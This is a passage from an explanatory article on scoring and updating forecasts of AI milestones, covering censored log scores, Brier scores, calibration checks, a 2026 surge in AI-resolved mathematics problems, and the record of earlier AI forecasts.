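The chance that an event will actually happen by a given date also depends on non-technical factors, which some forecasts exclude. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supplies. From August 2026 the group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible. If a forecast that assumes no slowdown gives a 40% chance by some date, and there is a 25% chance of a slowdown that would delay the event past that date, the full forecast is 0.75 × 40%, or 30%.

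## Updating and scoring the forecast

A timing forecast is a probability distribution over waiting times, but each milestone provides at most one observed time to test it against, and most of the important milestones have not happened yet. Scoring only those that have happened would favour forecasters who expected everything early, so a fair score also has to include the time that has passed so far without the others happening.

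### A score for unfinished waits

The standard choice is the censored log score, which also helps analysts choose a number of phases: log f(t) for a jump at time t, or log S(c) for a wait still running at time c. *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) proves that this score is proper, which means that no other forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. Suppose observation stops at a fixed time C, the true distribution has density f and survival function S, and the forecast has g and G in their place. The expected score is then

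$$S(C)\,\ln G(C) + \int_0^C f(u)\,\ln g(u)\,du.$$

This is an average log probability that counts "still waiting at C" as one of the possible outcomes, and it is highest when the forecast matches the true distribution. This reasoning applies only if the stopping time is unrelated to the wait. The formula uses nothing after C, so two forecasts that differ only after C get the same score. Ten years of good scores are therefore no evidence about a forecast's tail beyond ten years.

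Suppose a project has gone six years without a jump. An exponential distribution with a mean of six years gave this a probability of 0.37, and a three-stage Erlang with the same mean gave it 0.42. Their log scores, in natural logarithms, are −1.00 and −0.86, and the likelihood ratio is only 1.15. If the two models began at even odds, the Erlang's probability is now 53%. Other observations can distinguish the models better.

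| Observation | Exponential | Three-stage Erlang | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at year 1 (density per year) | 0.141 | 0.038 | Exponential, by a factor of 3.7 |
| Jump at year 6 (density per year) | 0.061 | 0.112 | Erlang, by 1.8 |
| No jump by year 6 | 0.37 | 0.42 | Erlang, by 1.15 |
| No jump by year 24 | 0.018 | 0.0005 | Exponential, by 35 |

A wait without a jump favours the Erlang by a factor of at most 1.34, after about three years. If the wait continues past year seven, it soon starts to favour the exponential, which has the longer tail. If the Erlang is right, it takes about 12 complete waits, on average, to favour it by a factor of 20. If the exponential is right, five or six are enough to favour it by the same factor, because the Erlang makes very early jumps so unlikely.

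### Scores at fixed dates

Someone planning for 2030 may only want to know how good the forecast is for that date. The Brier score measures this as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the jump has happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. In the example, the exponential gave a 63% chance of a jump within six years and the Erlang 58%. With no jump by then, they score 0.40 and 0.33. Scoring the same forecast at one, three and six years shows which part of the curve is wrong, but these scores aren't independent, because a jump in the second year settles the outcome for every later date.

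Tracking sometimes ends before the chosen date, for example because a benchmark's owners retire it. Leaving such benchmarks out biases the score if the owners tend to retire those that AI has nearly solved. The usual correction weights each remaining benchmark by the inverse of its chance of still being tracked, so one with an 80% chance counts 1.25 times. But *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* shows that several popular scores, including a version of the Brier score averaged over many dates, are not proper when data are censored (cut off early) like this, so a false forecast can beat the true one on average.

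*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) solves this more generally by converting the forecast into a prediction of what the observer will see. If tracking stops after four years, the converted forecast covers each possible jump date within those years, plus a single outcome for "no jump seen". Any proper scoring rule then works as usual.

Ranking milestones correctly is much easier than dating them. The C-index, a common measure in medical research, is the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order. A forecaster who dates every milestone exactly ten years too late still gets a perfect C-index. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating survival models, argues against relying on the C-index.

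### Calibration across many milestones

A forecaster with many milestones can check calibration even if most are unresolved. Each milestone's accumulated hazard is −ln S(t), where S is the forecast survival function and t is the date of the jump, or today's date if it hasn't happened. If the forecasts are right, the number of jumps should on average equal the sum of these hazards, whatever the shapes of the curves. Suppose the accumulated hazards of 40 milestones sum to 12, and 20 of the jumps have happened. If the milestones are independent, the standard deviation is about √12, or 3.5, so 20 jumps is 2.3 standard deviations above the expected number, and the forecasts probably put the jumps too late.

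AI milestones are rarely independent. One better training method can bring forward dozens of them, so twenty early jumps may amount to only a few separate surprises.

Forecasters should test a model only on outcomes that came after its forecasts. With yearly data, this means fitting the model to data through the end of 2023, scoring it on 2024, then refitting it and scoring it on 2025. Later knowledge can still leak in through the choice of milestones or their recorded dates. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website on which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks problems posed by Paul Erdős. Between January 2024 and August 2025, the site changed the status of 111 problems from open to solved, but mathematicians had solved some of them years earlier. An analyst who treated the dates of these changes as the dates of the solutions would see a burst of progress that partly reflects better record-keeping.

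### A change of rate in mathematics

Every model so far assumes that past data can be used to estimate the hazard, at least on some clock. That assumption failed in mathematics in 2026. In mid-2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models.

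djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

The earlier period therefore had at most 31 resolutions in 34 years, or 0.91 a year. At that constant rate, the expected number in six months is

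$$\frac{31}{34} \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.46.$$

If resolutions were independent, the chance of 32 or more would be below one in $10^{46}$. The rate has risen at least seventyfold.

Older studies of how long conjectures stay open give similar baselines. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for AI Impacts, Bergal (2020) applied the Kaplan–Meier method to conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that an exponential distribution with a half-life of 117 years fitted the waits closely. That is a hazard of about 0.6% a year, which predicts 0.3 resolutions among 100 open problems in six months. In *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) estimated a hazard of 1% a year from 144 Wikipedia conjectures, 60 of which had been settled. That hazard predicts 0.5 resolutions among 100 open problems in six months.

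Neither study shows that mathematical discovery is memoryless. Bergal warns that people may remember old conjectures better if someone solved them, and that especially hard ones may become more famous. Hisano and Sornette found that log-normal and inverse Gaussian waits fitted about as well as exponential ones. They also warned that the number of new conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with world population, and that this growth hides the true distribution. Such growth is far too small to explain 2026. If the rate of resolutions had also grown by 2% a year since 1992, the prediction for six months would rise only from 0.46 to about 0.6.

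Hisano and Sornette also forecast a 41% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem, a central question about the limits of computation, by 2024. Nobody did, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.17. The 41% estimate seems to leave out the time already waited. At 1% a year, the chance of a solution within 53 years of the problem's statement in 1971 is 41%. But 41 of those years had passed by 2012, so the chance for the remaining 12 was only 11%.

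### How much the count can bear

Ranking problems by mentions measures attention, which may differ from importance or difficulty. Recent resolutions could also be over-represented if the count includes papers written in response to them. But the change is too large for this bias to explain. Even if the list had missed nine out of ten earlier resolutions, the corrected rate would predict fewer than five in six months.

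A different ranking, ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), also shows a large change. It orders problems by importance, based on pairwise comparisons by language models. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that a single OpenAI release on 6 October included results on 90 of the 500 problems.

Linked results are a more serious complication, because one method can settle several problems and one theorem can imply others. Li and colleagues note that the October release held 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. ProofAtlas also groups related problems into families, but members of a family can hold separate ranks, so one advance can count several times. If the 32 resolutions came from only five independent advances, the chance of five or more in six months under the old rate would still be only about one in 9,000. That is low enough to reject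 the old rate, but the new rate becomes much less certain. Its standard error is about 18% with 32 independent events and 45% with five.

It also matters what counts as a resolution. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so its success rate was 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier announcement. The roughly 3,600 failures are censored waits, and any estimate of the hazard has to include them.

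More effort alone probably doesn't explain the change, because the results took an average of about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing time. The chance of success per unit of effort must therefore have risen a lot. Measuring that rise would require the number of attempts on each problem, but OpenAI published summaries of the attempts for only ten results.

Updating the old model with the new data would not have fixed it. The average becomes 63 resolutions in 34.5 years, or 0.9 every six months, because the long quiet period still dominates. If each of the 68 remaining problems instead has the same 32% chance of being resolved as in the latest six months, about 22 will be resolved in the next six. The number could be lower if the easiest problems were resolved first, or higher if the AI models keep improving. Both forecasts are worth recording now, because by June 2027 there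 will be enough evidence to choose between them.

### How soon acceleration becomes visible

A seventyfold step is easy to detect, but gradual acceleration is much harder. Li and colleagues, whose model has each AI improvement speed up the next, calculate how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish acceleration from a steady rate. Let ℓ be the increase in the logarithm of the arrival rate with each improvement, and z the normal quantile for the accepted error rate, which is 1.645 for 5%. When ℓ is small, the minimum number is about

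$$n^* \approx (12z^2)^{1/3}\,\ell^{-2/3}.$$

After k improvements the log rate has risen by kℓ, and the evidence from each new wait is roughly proportional to the square of that rise. The total evidence after n waits therefore grows as $\ell^2 n^3$, so the number of waits needed to reach a fixed level of evidence scales as $\ell^{-2/3}$.

With an error rate of 5%, $(12z^2)^{1/3}$ is 3.19. If each improvement doubles capability and the feedback exponent is 0.39, ℓ is 0.39 × ln 2 = 0.27, and the formula gives 3.19 × 2.39, or 7.6. The exact answer is 9. The two differ because the formula is only approximate when ℓ is this large.

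| Gain from each improvement | Formula | Exact minimum | Average months until the decision | Average months left before the explosion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 129 | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 29 | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 7.6 | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 3.4 | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Tracking small improvements gives the earliest warning because it provides many waiting times to compare. An observer who tracks doublings becomes confident only after a 512-fold gain, when less than a tenth of the expected time remains.

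These figures assume an unusually well-informed observer, who sees every improvement, knows exactly when it arrived, and already knows both the starting rate and ℓ. They also assume that acceleration begins at the start of the record, so they do not cover a field that is steady for years and then speeds up. If the starting rate is unknown, Li and colleagues expect the observer to need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they have not proved it. For doublings, that would be about 14 improvements, leaving less than two weeks on average. If ℓ could be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of improvements would be enough.

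The 5% error rate also applies to a single decision, so someone who tests again after every improvement has many more chances of a false alarm. With independent monthly tests at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

### The record of AI milestone forecasts

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that was one of the largest tests of long-range forecasting. Its 169 participants included experts and superforecasters, who have an outstanding record on earlier questions. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. The 38 questions also covered subjects such as renewable energy and nuclear weapons, so the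 result is only partly about AI.

Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* AI did win gold, so the forecast has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible. This one miss doesn't show that superforecasters are poorly calibrated, because a well-calibrated forecaster can miss this badly and the page selects its examples to show that AI keeps surprising experts.

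It also gives the community forecasts for general AI on the prediction website Metaculus. The predicted date was 2049 in 2021, 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. A good forecast should already allow for foreseeable news, so its revisions should not be predictable. The passing of time without general AI should, if anything, have pushed the date later. The two large moves earlier suggest that forecasters had underestimated the pace, but two moves are too few to prove it.

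Forecasts made one year ahead did better in 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* describes a survey of 421 people that was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the survey's combined forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. A writer at the blog Planned Obsolescence answered the same survey and was somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. All respondents could draw on recent trends, but OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, so a fair comparison should separate those who answered before the announcement from those who answered after it.

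The evidence from 2026 is more mixed. Cotra's January forecast for the longest time horizon looked too low by March, and the AI Futures Project's August model gave less than a 4% chance to the research speedup that the project inferred in November. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions up to its 2026 edition, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits. The success rate alone doesn't show whether the predictions were well calibrated, because 48% would be excellent for predictions made with 50% confidence and poor for predictions made with 90%.

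Individual grades depend on wording and timing. The 2026 edition counts the prediction that a Chinese laboratory would lead a major leaderboard as a hit because Kimi K3 came first on a web development ranking in July, although it was not the best model overall. Another prediction, that opposition to data centres would sway elections in November, received a partial hit before the elections had taken place. A scoring system with censoring would have treated the effect on the elections as unresolved.

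### When to update and when to discard

The abrupt choice between keeping and discarding a model is easier if the forecast allows for a change of rate from the start. Suppose that in 2025 a forecaster had assigned a 99% probability to the old rate for the 100 mathematics problems and 1% to a rate fifty times as high. Three independent resolutions in one month would have raised the probability of the higher rate from 1% to 97%. If all three had followed from one theorem and counted as a single event, that probability would have stayed near 1%. Such a forecast reacts quickly, but only if the forecaster counts linked events correctly.

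When a forecast misses:

1. Check the record before the model. Look for backdated events, linked events, changed definitions and waits that the data set leaves out.
2. Measure the waits on a second clock. If they still fit in attempts or compute, keep the hazard and revise the forecast of effort.
3. Update the parameters if the model gave the outcome a reasonable probability and its misses fall on both sides.
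4. Discard the model, or the data from before the change, if the misses keep falling on one side after an update or if the updated model still makes the latest outcomes almost impossible.
5. Set the limits for these decisions in advance. A forecaster might investigate results that had less than a 5% chance and replace the model below 0.1%, with stricter limits for frequent checks.
6. Keep the discarded model's scores in the published record, and score its replacement only on outcomes that come after the switch.
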